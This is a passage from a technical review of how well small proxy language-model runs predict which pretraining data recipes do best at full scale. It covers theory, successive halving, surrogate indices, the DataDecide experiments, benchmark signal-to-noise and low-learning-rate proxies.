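for an input x, where the sum runs over m units and σ is a fixed function. Random numbers fill the first layer, u, which never changes. Training adjusts only the weights θ, starting from zero. It takes T steps at learning rate η, uses K fresh examples per step and reduces the squared error. The number of units, m, is the network's width.

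Each data recipe teaches a target function, and the labels contain no noise, so the same input always comes with the same answer. An infinitely wide network could learn the target exactly. Its loss on the validation data would then depend only on how well the target suits those data. Suppose recipes A and B have different losses in this limit. The theorem states that there are constants m₀, T₀, c₀, α and η_max such that, whenever m ≥ m₀, T ≥ T₀ and

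c₀/T ≤ η ≤ min(αKm, η_max)

the recipe with the lower loss in the limit also has the lower expected loss in the finite network.

Wang and colleagues describe the argument as a contest between drift and variance. Drift is the average movement of the weights toward the target, and variance is the scatter from drawing random examples at each step. In the detailed proof, the error on the training distribution is at most

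a₁/m + a₂(1 − ηλ)^T + a₃η/(Km) + a₄ exp(−a₅m)

where λ measures how fast the slowest part of the learning proceeds and the a's are constants. The first term comes from the finite width, the second from unfinished training, the third from the scatter, and the last from the chance of a bad first layer. A low learning rate shrinks the third term. It must not be too low, though, or the second term stays large, which is why the theorem puts a floor of c₀/T under it.

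When this training error is small, each recipe's validation loss is close to its limit. The proof brings both losses within a third of the gap between the limits, so they must be in the same order as the limits. This is the same argument as for the 2e bound, with e equal to a third of the gap and the infinitely wide network in place of the full run. The loss of a large, well-tuned network would also be close to the limit, so the recipes would rank the same on small and large networks.

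The theorem's guarantee applies only above a threshold m₀, which depends on the recipes and for which the paper gives no value. The deviation in validation loss grows with the square root of the training error, which falls as 1/m at best. For close recipes, which are the ones developers most need help with, the proof therefore requires at least four times the width when the gap halves. The recipes' curves can also cross below the threshold. In the invented example, B wins at every scale above 1,024, which is consistent with a theorem of this kind, but a proxy at C = 1 is below the threshold. The formal result also concerns the average over runs, so a team with a single run per recipe still has to deal with sampling noise.

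One of the theorem's conditions cannot hold as the paper states it. The proof needs a fixed positive lower bound on λ, which comes from the *kernel*, a function that measures how similarly the network treats two inputs. The kernel's eigenvalues set the speed of learning for different patterns in the data, and the paper requires them to have a positive minimum. But the inputs fill a continuous region, so there are infinitely many eigenvalues, and their sum is finite because the features are bounded. Infinitely many numbers with a positive minimum cannot have a finite sum. The condition can hold when there are only finitely many possible inputs. The published proof does not establish the general case, though another proof may well do so.

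The theorem also fits the recommended practice loosely, because it describes networks that have nearly reached their best loss. Wang and colleagues advise a learning rate 10 to 100 times below the usual one, and a language model trained at that rate for the usual number of steps would normally stop far short of its best loss. Support for the practice therefore comes from their experiments with language models, not from this proof.

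Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, learn in all their layers, unlike random-feature models, so their features depend on the data recipe. Text is not noise-free either, since the same opening words can continue in many ways. And developers scale transformers by adding layers and tokens as well as width. Wang and colleagues call the extension to transformers an open challenge. They also cite a contrary theoretical result. Gu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that the best ratio of factual to web-scraped data can shift substantially between small and large models.

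### Dropping weak candidates along the way

Another approach, *successive halving*, starts with a short proxy run for every candidate, discards the worse half, gives the rest more compute and repeats. With 16 recipes, a team might train all of them for 1 unit of compute each, the best eight for 2 more, the best four for 4 more and the best two for 8 more. Each round uses 16 units, so the search uses 64. Training all 16 recipes as far as the two finalists would take 240.

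Jamieson and Talwalkar (2016) analyzed the method in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*. The "arms" are slot machines, and the classic problem is to find the one with the best average payout. Payouts are random draws around a fixed average, so concentration inequalities apply, but the loss in a training run drifts downward as training goes on. Jamieson and Talwalkar therefore assume nothing about randomness and require only that each candidate's loss, ℓᵢ(t) after t units of training, settles toward some limit νᵢ.

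The guarantee depends on how fast that happens. An *envelope* γ(t) is a function that never increases and satisfies

|ℓᵢ(t) − νᵢ| ≤ γ(t)

for every candidate. Two candidates whose limits differ by Δ must be in the right order once γ(t) has fallen to Δ/2. This is again the 2e argument, but with an e that shrinks as training continues. Let tᵢ be the time at which the envelope reaches half the gap between candidate i and the best. Successive halving returns the best of n candidates if the total budget exceeds

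2⌈log₂ n⌉ (n + Σ tᵢ)

where the sum covers all candidates except the best. A team can run the method without knowing the envelope or the gaps, but it then doesn't know whether its budget was large enough.

The required budget can be far larger than the one at which the curves cross. In the invented example, the curves cross at C = 1,024. The smallest envelope that covers both is C^(−0.1), which doesn't fall to 0.05, half the gap between the limits, until C = 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion units. The required budget is this large because the guarantee has to hold for every pair of curves that fits inside the envelope, including pairs that cross much later.

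Because the envelope is unknown, *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) runs successive halving several times with different settings. Some searches start with many candidates and very short first rounds, and others with few candidates and long first rounds, which protect candidates that start slowly. In a pool where half the recipes resemble A, a single search with a short first round would discard B at C = 1, before it could overtake them.

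If the last round trains its candidates at full scale, the full-scale loss can serve as the limit, and the envelope reaches zero there. In a search that uses only proxies, the error relative to the full run stops shrinking once the proxy reaches its maximum size and length. Training a model of 125 million parameters for longer brings it closer to the best loss for a model of that size, but the recipes may rank differently by that loss than they would at 100 billion parameters. The remaining error is the e of the earlier bound, so the guarantee covers only candidates that differ by more than 2e at full scale.

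### Conditions for a valid surrogate

Medicine and economics have a similar problem. The outcomes that matter most can take years to observe, so researchers use a *surrogate*, such as tumor size in place of survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out when several short-term measures can together be used to estimate a treatment's long-term effect.

They combine two datasets. An experiment records who received the treatment and the short-term measures S, but not the long-term outcome Y. A second dataset records S and Y, but not the treatment. The researcher uses the second dataset to predict Y from S, applies the prediction to everyone in the experiment and compares the treated and untreated groups. This yields the true average effect under three conditions, all of which allow for background characteristics X:

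- *Unconfoundedness*: within the experiment, treatment is as good as random given X.
- *Surrogacy*: given S and X, the treatment carries no further information about Y.
- *Comparability*: the relation between S and Y, given X, is the same in both datasets.

For a developer, the treatment is a data intervention, S is a set of small-run results and Y is the full run's performance. The second dataset would be earlier recipes that the developer trained at both sizes. Unconfoundedness is easy to meet, since the developer decides which run gets the change. Surrogacy is much harder to meet. Recipes B and D have the same loss at C = 1 but different losses at full scale, so knowing the recipe helps predict the full run even when the loss at C = 1 is known. A second measurement at C = 10 would help, because the two losses there are 2.694 and 2.735. Athey and colleagues likewise argue that several surrogates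 are usually safer than one.

The comparison with medicine is limited because tumor size can affect the same patient's survival, whereas a small model has no influence on a large one. The two models' results are related only because both depend on the data. Surrogacy therefore requires the small-run results to capture everything about the recipe that matters at full scale.

Comparability fails if the new recipe differs in kind from the earlier ones. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that uses clicks on advertisements to predict purchases. The prediction works for informative advertisements but fails for clickbait, which attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. A search that tries thousands of recipes and keeps those with the best small-run scores risks the same failure.

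No test on these two datasets can show that the conditions are false, because neither records both treatment and outcome for the same person. If surrogacy fails and the outcome can take any value, the data are consistent with an effect of any size, so bounding the error again requires an assumption about size. If the part of the effect that bypasses the surrogates is at most c, and the other conditions hold, the estimate is off by at most c.

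Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training program for welfare recipients in California, using a randomized trial in Riverside County that followed 5,445 people for nine years. The program raised the employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years, but by 11.7 points, nearly twice as much, in the first six quarters. The researchers used those six quarters as surrogates, with data from three other counties to link them to the long-term outcome, and estimated a nine-year effect of 6.1 points. When they used only one quarter, they estimated 1.1 points.

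Athey and colleagues had the complete records, so they could also check the conditions. With six quarters of data, they found no sign that surrogacy failed. Comparability did fail, by a small but statistically clear margin (a test statistic of −3.0), even though the estimate was close to the truth. Without the surrogacy condition, the same data would have been consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. The good estimate depended on conditions that they could check only with the full nine years of data. They propose building a library of surrogates that have matched long-term results in past studies.

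### What a smaller budget gives up

König and colleagues argue more generally that there is "no free lunch" in approximating large experiments, because every saving in compute brings assumptions that can invalidate the conclusion and that researchers sometimes cannot test. For proxy models, the assumption is external validity, in the strict sense that an intervention has the same effect at both scales.

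The general claim rests on comparing proxy models with two alternatives. One is to analyze existing large models, but these differ in many ways at once. Newer models tend to have both newer architectures and newer data, for example, so it is hard to attribute an improvement to either one. The other is to compare documents that a single large model trained on with documents it did not. But training on one document changes the parameters that process all the others, so the comparisons are not independent.

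Another option is to keep the large model and use an intervention that takes less compute, for instance fine-tuning on a new source instead of pretraining on it. Fine-tuning may have a different effect, however. König and colleagues point to privacy research, where repeated fine-tuning on a document makes a model leak more of it than a single pass during pretraining would. OP-Mix also takes this approach. It avoids the step from a small model to a large one, but it assumes that merged adapters behave like a model trained on the mixture.

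König and colleagues survey research designs rather than prove a theorem, and they don't quantify the loss of validity. Their condition for proxy models is also stricter than many decisions require. A developer who only needs to pick the better of two recipes can tolerate a change in the size of the effect as long as its sign stays the same. König and colleagues do allow for effects that change predictably with scale, which a fitted curve could capture.

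König and colleagues also give the main replies to their own warning. A developer can check a proxy by training a larger model. Researchers can learn over time which predictions prove accurate, and König and colleagues consider forecasts of pretraining loss fairly dependable, unlike forecasts of some other outcomes. Theory may also justify some designs. They cite Wang and colleagues as evidence that conclusions about data no longer hold when other training settings change, but Wang and colleagues also propose the low learning rate as a remedy.

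The first of these replies affects how a team should divide its budget. With 1,024 units of compute, it could compare recipes A and B 512 times at C = 1 or once at C = 512. The 512 small comparisons would measure A's lead of 0.100 precisely. The single larger comparison would be noisier, but it would measure a lead that has shrunk to 0.007. If the full run has C = 10,000, where B is ahead by 0.020, the small comparisons miss the true effect by 0.120 and the larger one by 0.028, apart from noise. Both favor A, so the team could detect the shrinking lead only by running the larger comparison and checking it against a result at C = 1.

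## Experiments that trained both the small and the large models

The most direct test of a proxy is to train every candidate recipe at both sizes and count the proxy's mistakes. Researchers usually run easier tests. According to Magnusson and colleagues, others before them either trained one large model on the recipe that won the small runs and showed that it did well, or forecast the scores of a few large models and reported a low error. The first test leaves the regret unknown, because any of the rejected recipes might have been better. A forecast with a low error can still lead to the wrong choice, as it did for the four invented recipes in the first section. With a full run for every candidate, researchers can measure decision accuracy and regret without assuming anything about how losses change with scale.

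### DataDecide

Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models for DataDecide, using 25 data recipes, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds for each combination. This took about 820,000 H100 GPU hours. Some of the recipes are public corpora, such as C4 and FineWeb-Edu. Others remove one source from a corpus, such as computer code or Reddit posts, keep only the documents that a quality classifier scores highest, or mix two corpora in different proportions. They trained every model on about 100 tokens per parameter, five times the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues found optimal, because developers often train small models for longer to make them cheaper to use.

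All three seeds ran to completion at 1 billion parameters. At smaller sizes, only the first seed was certain to finish, and the other two had a compute cap. The true winner of each pair is the recipe with the higher accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, averaged over its three large runs.

Ranking the recipes by their accuracy at 150 million parameters correctly predicted which would do better at 1 billion in about 80% of pairs. A 150-million-parameter run uses about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run by the 6ND formula, so testing all 25 recipes at the smaller size takes about half the compute of one run at the larger size. Decision accuracy, the share of pairs ranked correctly, rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the compute.

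Twenty-five recipes make 300 pairs, so at 80% accuracy the proxy misorders 60 of them. The best recipe appears in only 24 pairs, so a proxy could in principle rank it last and still reach 80%.

A simple model gives a better idea of what to expect. Suppose that small-run and full-run scores follow a joint bell curve with correlation r. The decision accuracy is then

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

which equals 80% when r is 0.81. If two recipes differ at full scale by two standard deviations of the recipes' scores, the proxy orders them correctly 97% of the time. For a difference of one standard deviation the figure is 83%, and for a quarter of one it is 60%, not much better than a coin flip. A team that picks the proxy's favorite out of 25 gets the true best a little under half the time. The average regret is still only 0.38 standard deviations, against 1.97 for a random pick, because the recipes that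 the proxy confuses with the best one tend to be good too.

Some of the 60 errors may come from noise in the large runs rather than from the proxy. For some recipes, the standard deviation between seeds at 1 billion parameters reached 2 points on most benchmarks. With three runs per recipe, the difference between two such recipes again has a standard error of 1.6 points, so even the large runs may rank close pairs incorrectly.

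Magnusson and colleagues also tried to do better by fitting curves to several sizes. For each recipe, their standard method fits the loss as

L(C) = A/C^α + E

and then fits an S-shaped curve that converts loss to accuracy. Neither this method nor seven variants chose better than ranking at a single size with the same compute. Even when the standard method used every size below 1 billion, its forecasts missed the large model's accuracy by 3.1 points on average. Those smaller runs together cost 78% as much as the large run.

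In theory, curves have an advantage because they can predict crossings. Magnusson and colleagues saw the recipes' curves cross often, though they found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. A likely reason the curves did poorly is that each has its own fitting error, which doesn't cancel when two recipes are compared.

All recipes at a given size shared one learning rate and batch size, so the experiment doesn't show whether the ranking would stay the same if each recipe were tuned separately.

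### The choice of benchmark and score

The 80% figure applies to an average over ten benchmarks, and results vary widely between them. For ARC Easy, a set of simpler school science questions, models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target gave useful rankings. For BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, only partly trained versions of the large models did better than guessing.

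Heineman and colleagues used the DataDecide models to measure decision accuracy from 150 million to 1 billion parameters on 30 benchmarks. They scored each benchmark in its usual way (the share of correct answers, for most) and also in bits per byte, which is the loss on the text of the correct answer divided by its length. Some of their results, in percent:

| Benchmark | Content | Usual score | Bits per byte |
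|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | school science | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| ARC Challenge | harder school science | 83.3 | 95.0 |
| HellaSwag | plausible continuations of a text | 74.3 | 95.3 |
| PIQA | everyday physical tasks | 73.3 | 72.7 |
| SocialIQA | social situations | 55.0 | 80.0 |
| Minerva MATH | competition mathematics | 51.0 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 46.0 | 76.7 |
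| Average of all 30 | | 77.0 | 83.7 |

In the right-hand column, Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy with the same measure at both sizes. The 90% for Minerva MATH is therefore how often small models correctly predict which recipe will make a large model assign more probability to the written solutions, not which large model will solve more problems.

Magnusson and colleagues tested the harder case, using probabilities measured in the small model to predict the large model's accuracy. With measures such as the average probability of the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length, decision accuracy passed 80% on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming benchmarks. This took 0.01% of the target model's compute, about enough to train a model with 10 million parameters. On the programming benchmarks, decision accuracy had been close to chance when the small models were scored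 on accuracy. On two mathematics benchmarks, it stayed near chance with either score and rose above 80% only when the researchers also scored the large models by probability.

Probabilities have the largest advantage over accuracy when the proxy is very small. Once a proxy had more than about a tenth of the target's compute, accuracy tended to predict better, and the decision accuracy of the probability measures sometimes fell. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that one of these measures, the total probability of all answer options, right and wrong, may reflect how much text from the benchmark's subject area a model has seen. A recipe can raise this total without helping the model tell right answers from wrong ones, which would explain why the measure stops improving near full scale.

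### Signal and noise

Heineman and colleagues wanted to know in advance which benchmarks a developer can trust, and drew on results from 465 models. Their *signal* is the spread between recipes:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

Their *noise* is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few saved versions, again divided by the average. If 25 recipes score between 30% and 36%, and a single run's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 12.

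Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well. HellaSwag has little noise but also little signal, because models' scores on it lie close together, while ARC Challenge has a lot of both. The signal-to-noise ratio accounted for 63% of the variation in decision accuracy across benchmarks and small model sizes. On Minerva MATH, scoring by bits per byte instead of exact answers raised the ratio at 1 billion parameters from 1.9 to 88.6.

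Measuring noise between saved versions of one model takes far less compute than measuring noise between seeds, but the two kinds of noise are different. To compare them, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 more models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different initial parameters and ten with different document orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more across the final checkpoints of one run also varied more between runs (R² of 0.82 for the initial parameters and 0.86 for the order). A developer can therefore use one run to spot unreliable benchmarks, though the two kinds of noise may not be equally large.

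For the same reason, it can help to average a model's scores over its last few checkpoints instead of using only the final one. This requires more evaluation but no extra training. With proxies of 60 million parameters and scores in bits per byte, averaging raised decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%. On individual benchmarks, the gains were mostly under one point, and accuracy fell slightly on a few. Averaging also helped when the researchers stopped a run early and tried to predict the ranking at its end.

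Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios also improved decision accuracy, by 2.6 points, even though it made the test shorter. The gain might be smaller for models that weren't used to choose the subjects. Heineman and colleagues suspected that mislabeled questions partly caused the noise. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of questions had errors, ten were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak support, since MMLU has 57 subjects and chance would produce an overlap of about seven.

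The ratio depends on both the benchmark and the set of candidates. DataDecide's recipes range from lightly filtered web text to heavily selected corpora. A team comparing five settings of one filter would see less signal on every benchmark and should expect more mistakes.

### Ten very different datasets

*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) compared losses across an even wider range of data. Six of its ten training sets came from existing collections, including Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and Markdown files. Selection algorithms produced the other four, including one made up of documents selected because they seemed likely to harm performance most. The large models had 760 million parameters. The main proxies had 57 million and used 175 times less compute.

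The researchers measured how well the proxies' losses on six test sets tracked those of the large models across the ten training sets. The losses tracked closely on C4, the Pile (a mixed corpus), HellaSwag and LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, but less closely on two question-answering sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA. Proxies with about 40 million parameters and 370 times less compute than the large models still tracked their losses well on the first four sets and poorly on the other two.

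High correlations are easier to get when the training sets differ this much. Suppose a straight line predicts the large model's loss from the small one's with a typical error of 0.05. If the predicted losses have a standard deviation of 0.5 across the training sets, R² is 0.99. If the standard deviation is only 0.05, as it might be for several versions of one corpus, the same error gives an R² of 0.5. The experiment is good evidence that small models can be used to compare training sets as different as Wikipedia and Markdown, but it is less helpful to a developer adjusting a filter's threshold.

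On HellaSwag and on COPA, a test of cause and effect, some proxies scored no better than chance, yet their losses still tracked those of the large models. This happens because accuracy is too coarse to reflect small improvements. If a better dataset raises the probability of the right answer from 15% to 22% while a wrong answer keeps 40%, the proxy still gets the question wrong, but its loss falls by 0.55 bits. A larger model may learn enough from the same dataset to give the right answer the highest probability.

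Khaddaj and colleagues also used proxies to choose individual documents. Their method estimates how much each document would help on a target benchmark and keeps the most helpful ones. They computed these estimates with models of 125 to 760 million parameters, then trained a 760-million-parameter model on each selection. Every selection clearly beat a random sample, but the benefit began to shrink once the proxy used about a quarter of the large model's compute. In the comparison of ten datasets, a 175-fold compute gap had done little harm. Document selection was probably more sensitive to the gap because choosing among 80 million text samples depends on much smaller differences.

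### Rank agreement for data mixtures

Three papers from 2026 examined data mixtures, in which the sources stay the same and only their proportions change. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest proxy that still works. They divided a web corpus into 24 topics and trained a proxy and a 1-billion-parameter target on each mixture. They scored the models by average bits per byte over 52 tasks. Proxies with 15, 30 and 60 million parameters had rank correlations of about 0.9 with the targets, but proxies with 1 million had a correlation of 0.73.

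RegMix, an earlier method for choosing mixtures, had apparently succeeded with proxies described as having 1 million parameters. After inspecting its code, Chen and colleagues concluded that those models were closer in size to their own 15-million-parameter proxies. The two groups seem to count parameters differently, as RegMix excludes the vocabulary embedding table. In the smallest *Olmix* model, this table holds about 1.6 million parameters, and a standard estimate puts the rest of the network at little more than 12,000. The 15-million-parameter model has about 1.6 million parameters outside the table. The "1 million" model that failed therefore had almost no capacity beyond its vocabulary.

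Despite a correlation of 0.9, the proxy's optimum was not the best choice. Chen and colleagues fitted a formula to the results of proxies with 30 million parameters and computed the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. At 1 billion parameters, that mixture did worse than one they had moved partway back toward the corpus's natural proportions, even though the formula predicted a higher loss for the second mixture. They attribute this to errors in the fit and in the step from small to large models. Minimizing predicted loss tends to select mixtures whose loss the formula underestimates, which is a form of the winner's problem from the section on concentration inequalities.

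Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, reanalyzed the RegMix data. RegMix had trained 512 proxies on different mixtures of 17 sources, each on 1 billion tokens. Mao and Du fitted several models to these results and used them to rank new mixtures at three sizes. One was LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees. Another was a formula from the statistics of blending ingredients:

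loss = Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

where xᵢ is the share of source i. The first sum treats the sources as independent, and the second, over pairs of sources, allows two of them to work better or worse together than apart. The coefficient for general web text and scientific papers from arXiv, for example, was −2.62. For a half-and-half mixture, the formula therefore predicts a loss 0.66 lower than the average of its predictions for the two sources alone.

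| Size of the test models | Mixtures | Shares only | With pairs | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 256 | 0.902 | 0.937 | 0.990 |
| 60 million | 256 | 0.892 | 0.939 | 0.986 |
| 1 billion | 64 | 0.879 | 0.975 | 0.962 |

The entries are rank correlations between predicted and actual losses. Each prediction draws on all 512 runs, which averages out much of their noise, so the entries do not show how well a single proxy run would predict. The reduced noise also makes scale bias easier to detect by comparing rows. At 1 million parameters, the only errors come from the fit and from noise. Any scale bias would lower the correlations further down the table, but they hardly fall. Scale bias seems to have had little effect on the ranking for validation loss on these sources.

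The 64 mixtures at 1 billion parameters are too few to show which method is best at that size. The 95% intervals are 0.949 to 0.985 for the formula with pairs and 0.913 to 0.982 for LightGBM. Mao and Du also report decision accuracy at 1 billion parameters, which was 93.7% for the formula with pairs and 92.7% for LightGBM. Their intervals of about one point either way are probably too narrow, because Mao and Du treat the 2,016 pairs of mixtures as independent even though each mixture appears in 63 of them.

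### Training on less of the data

The proxies described so far had fewer parameters than the full-scale models. DataDecide's saved checkpoints allow a comparison with proxies that were trained on fewer tokens instead. At equal compute, rankings from a larger model partway through training were as good as rankings from a smaller model that had finished training.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training*, drew 96 random mixtures of seven datasets and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of each. They compared these reference models with proxies trained on 2 to 12 billion tokens. The table gives rank correlations, averaged over general, programming and mathematics benchmarks.

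| Tokens per proxy | All 96 mixtures | Best quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 4 billion | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| 8 billion | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 12 billion | 0.82 | 0.57 |

The last column matters most to a developer, who wants to choose among good mixtures. Its correlations are lower, but the narrower range of scores is enough to explain a drop of this size. If scores follow a bell curve, a proxy with a correlation of 0.82 across all mixtures has one of about 0.57 within the best quarter. The proxies are probably as accurate for good mixtures as for bad ones, with the correlation falling only because the good mixtures' scores are closer together. The individual figures are also rough, because that quarter contains 24 mixtures.

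The correlation differed greatly between subjects, which the averages don't show. On mathematics, it was already 0.85 with 2 billion tokens and 0.97 with 12 billion. On general benchmarks, it was 0.12 with 2 billion tokens, −0.24 with 4 billion and only 0.54 with 12 billion. This may be because the reference models' scores were much closer together on the general benchmarks. There, 59.2% was enough for second place and 58.1% meant 94th, so almost all the models scored within about a point of each other. In mathematics, first place and 57th were almost ten points apart. When mixtures perform this similarly, a proxy can't rank them reliably, but choosing the wrong one makes little difference to the score.

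Li and colleagues' own method, DeMix, trains one model per dataset and averages their parameters to approximate a model trained on a mixture, much as OP-Mix does with adapters. When each dataset's model was trained on 30 billion tokens, the averaged models reached correlations of 0.81 overall and 0.59 in the best quarter, about the same as separate proxies trained on 12 billion tokens each.

Khaddaj and colleagues trained image classifiers with 0.7 million and 45 million parameters on reduced versions of CIFAR-10. They removed training images in several ways, for example at random or by taking out up to three quarters of one class, and measured how confidently each network classified four test images. Plotted against each other across the reduced datasets, the two networks' results lay close to a straight line. The experiment used only four test images, and it did not test whether results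 from a small sample of data predict results from a large one.

### Small targets

These experiments are affordable because their "large" models are small, mostly about 1 billion parameters. Khaddaj and colleagues stopped at 760 million because that was the most their academic budget allowed. The main exception is a check by Li and colleagues, who trained models with 8 billion parameters on twelve mixtures they had already tested at 1.7 billion. The mixtures' average ranks at the two sizes have a correlation of 0.84. The mixture that came first at 1.7 billion came second at 8 billion, behind one that had tied for third. Ten of the twelve mixtures came from searches that used proxy models, though, so they are not a random sample.

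DataDecide's largest runs used about 7 × 10²⁰ operations each. Beam used 3.3 × 10²⁴, about 4,700 times as much, whereas DataDecide's step from 150 million to 1 billion parameters multiplies compute by only 52. Beam's training also used about 1,000 tokens per active parameter, ten times DataDecide's ratio, and repeated some of the data. All these studies measure losses and scores on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, so they provide little evidence on whether small models can predict the effect of a filter meant to make a model safer.

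Nobody is likely to close this gap by repeating the experiment at full size. DataDecide's comparison uses 75 target runs, three for each of 25 recipes. At almost four weeks per run, the cluster that trained Beam would need more than five years to complete that many.

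## Experiments on how the proxy is trained: learning rate, tuning and repeated data

Part of the scale bias comes from how developers set up the proxy, and they can remove that part without training a larger model. The setup includes choosing *hyperparameters*, which are settings such as the learning rate, the batch size (how much text the model processes between updates) and the length of the run. A setting that suits one recipe better than another distorts the comparison in the same direction every time.

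Most comparisons, including DataDecide, use the same hyperparameters for every recipe for the sake of fairness. Wang and colleagues argue that this is the wrong test. The team that trains the full model tunes the hyperparameters to whatever dataset it receives, so the proxy should identify the recipe r with the lowest value of

min over λ of F(r, λ)

where F(r, λ) is the full-scale loss of recipe r with hyperparameters λ. A proxy with one fixed λ may favor a recipe only because λ happens to suit it.

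### A small change in learning rate that reverses a ranking

Wang and colleagues compared DCLM, a filtered web corpus, with a more strictly deduplicated version of it. Both drop documents in which repeated phrases make up too much of the text. For repeated five-word phrases, the limit is 15% of the characters in DCLM and 8% in the stricter version. For ten-word phrases, the limits are 10% and 3%.

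They trained a model with 125 million parameters on each version, using three seeds and two similar learning rates, both close to the best value for that model. At the lower rate, DCLM gave lower loss and higher average accuracy on five benchmarks. At the slightly higher rate, the stricter version did better on both. Since the model's size stayed the same, the learning rate alone reversed the ranking.

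A single training step is enough to show how this can happen. Let g be the gradient of the training loss, v the gradient of the validation loss, and H the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the validation loss curves. A step with learning rate η moves the parameters by −ηg, which changes the validation loss by approximately

−ηa + η²b/2, where a = v · g and b = gᵀHg

The number a measures how well a step that helps on the training text also helps on the test text. The number b measures how sharply the loss bends upward along that step. At a very low learning rate the squared term hardly matters, and the recipe with the larger a wins. At higher rates, a recipe with a large b loses ground. Recipes A and B change places at

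η = 2(a_A − a_B) / (b_A − b_B)

In an invented example, recipe A has a = 1.0 and b = 4, and recipe B has a = 0.9 and b = 2. With η = 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0098 and B by 0.0089. With η = 0.1, both lower it equally. With η = 0.2, A lowers it by 0.12 and B by 0.14.

The expansion shows why rankings depend on the learning rate, but not which ranking to trust. At its own best learning rate, a/b, each recipe lowers the loss by a²/(2b), which is 0.125 for A and about 0.20 for B. B is therefore the better recipe after tuning, even though A ranks first at a very low learning rate. Real training takes thousands of steps, so experiments are needed to test whether low rates identify the better recipe there.

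### Proxies with tiny learning rates

Wang and colleagues ran those experiments with 23 recipes. Ten were variations on the Pile, six mixed better- and worse-rated parts of the RedPajama web corpus, four were stricter deduplications of DCLM, and three were the existing corpora C4, DCLM and RefinedWeb. The proxies had 70 million or 125 million parameters, and the targets had 774 million or 1 billion. The researchers tuned the targets separately for each recipe over a grid of six learning rates, four batch sizes and three values of weight decay, which pulls the parameters toward zero. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

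With the usual learning rates, 3 × 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻³ depending on the model, the proxies' rankings had a correlation below 0.75 with those of the tuned 774-million-parameter target. With rates under 10⁻⁴, the correlation was above 0.92 for all three families of proxy. If the losses are normally distributed, a rise in correlation from 0.75 to 0.92 increases decision accuracy from about 78% to 88%, which reduces the number of wrongly ordered pairs from about 56 to 31 out of 253.

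The correlation with the 1-billion-parameter target was above 0.95. Wang and colleagues give the proxy's learning rate for this result as 10⁻⁵ in their introduction but 10⁻⁶ in a figure caption, which are 1/30 and 1/300 of the usual rate. The discrepancy makes little difference to the conclusion because rankings agreed well throughout that range.

Tiny learning rates also reduced regret, the gap between the best loss a team gets by training only the proxies' top few recipes at full scale and the best loss available. Regret could exceed 0.25 when the proxies used the usual rate, but it was consistently smaller and often close to zero with tiny rates. For comparison, the tuned losses of the six RedPajama recipes spanned a little over 0.2 at 1 billion parameters.

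Those six recipes also show that even a large model can mislead when the learning rate is wrong. At a rate of 3 × 10⁻³, the 1-billion-parameter model did best with 70% better-rated text and 30% worse-rated text. After tuning, an even split won by more than 0.05, and rates below 10⁻³ ranked the recipes correctly. (The rating measured resemblance to Wikipedia, which makes up little of the Pile, the source of the test text.)

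To find out why tiny learning rates work, the researchers computed the alignment term v · g at each of the first 2,000 steps and summed it. At low rates, the totals for a small and a large model ranked the recipes almost identically, with a correlation above 0.98. The small model's total also predicted the tuned large model's loss, with a correlation of about 0.88. It still predicted that loss at higher learning rates, where the small model's own loss had a correlation below 0.4. The first-order term therefore seems to carry over between sizes, and a tiny learning rate keeps the other terms from outweighing it.

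The method needs no extra compute and may save some. Rankings varied less between seeds, and proxies stopped after 27% of their steps had a correlation above 0.95 with the tuned target. Proxies stopped after 9% did worse because their learning rate was still warming up. The correlation stayed above 0.90 when the batch size or weight decay changed, as long as the learning rate was small. It stayed above 0.85 when training ran for up to 160 tokens per parameter instead of 20, though that check used only 14 recipes and a target with 410 million parameters.

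Wang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the learning rate from the one-step formula. The limit is proportional to the smallest difference in alignment between any two candidate recipes, so comparing five settings of one filter would require a lower rate than comparing five unrelated corpora. The rate also can't be too low, because 32-bit arithmetic rounds away changes smaller than about 10⁻⁷ to a parameter near 1.

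The choice of test text may make the method look somewhat better than it is. Ten of the 23 recipes come from the Pile, and the main test is loss on held-out text from the Pile. When a model has barely changed during training, its loss mostly reflects how closely its training text resembles the test text, which makes these ten recipes easy to tell from the rest. But the improvement also appeared on nearly all the benchmarks and separate subject areas, where the usual learning rate often gave correlations near zero or negative.

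A more serious limitation is that every run passed over its data only once, and Wang and colleagues leave repeated data to future work. A model trained with a tiny learning rate memorizes very little, so the proxy could fail to show the harm that repetition does in the full run.

### How much tuning a small model needs

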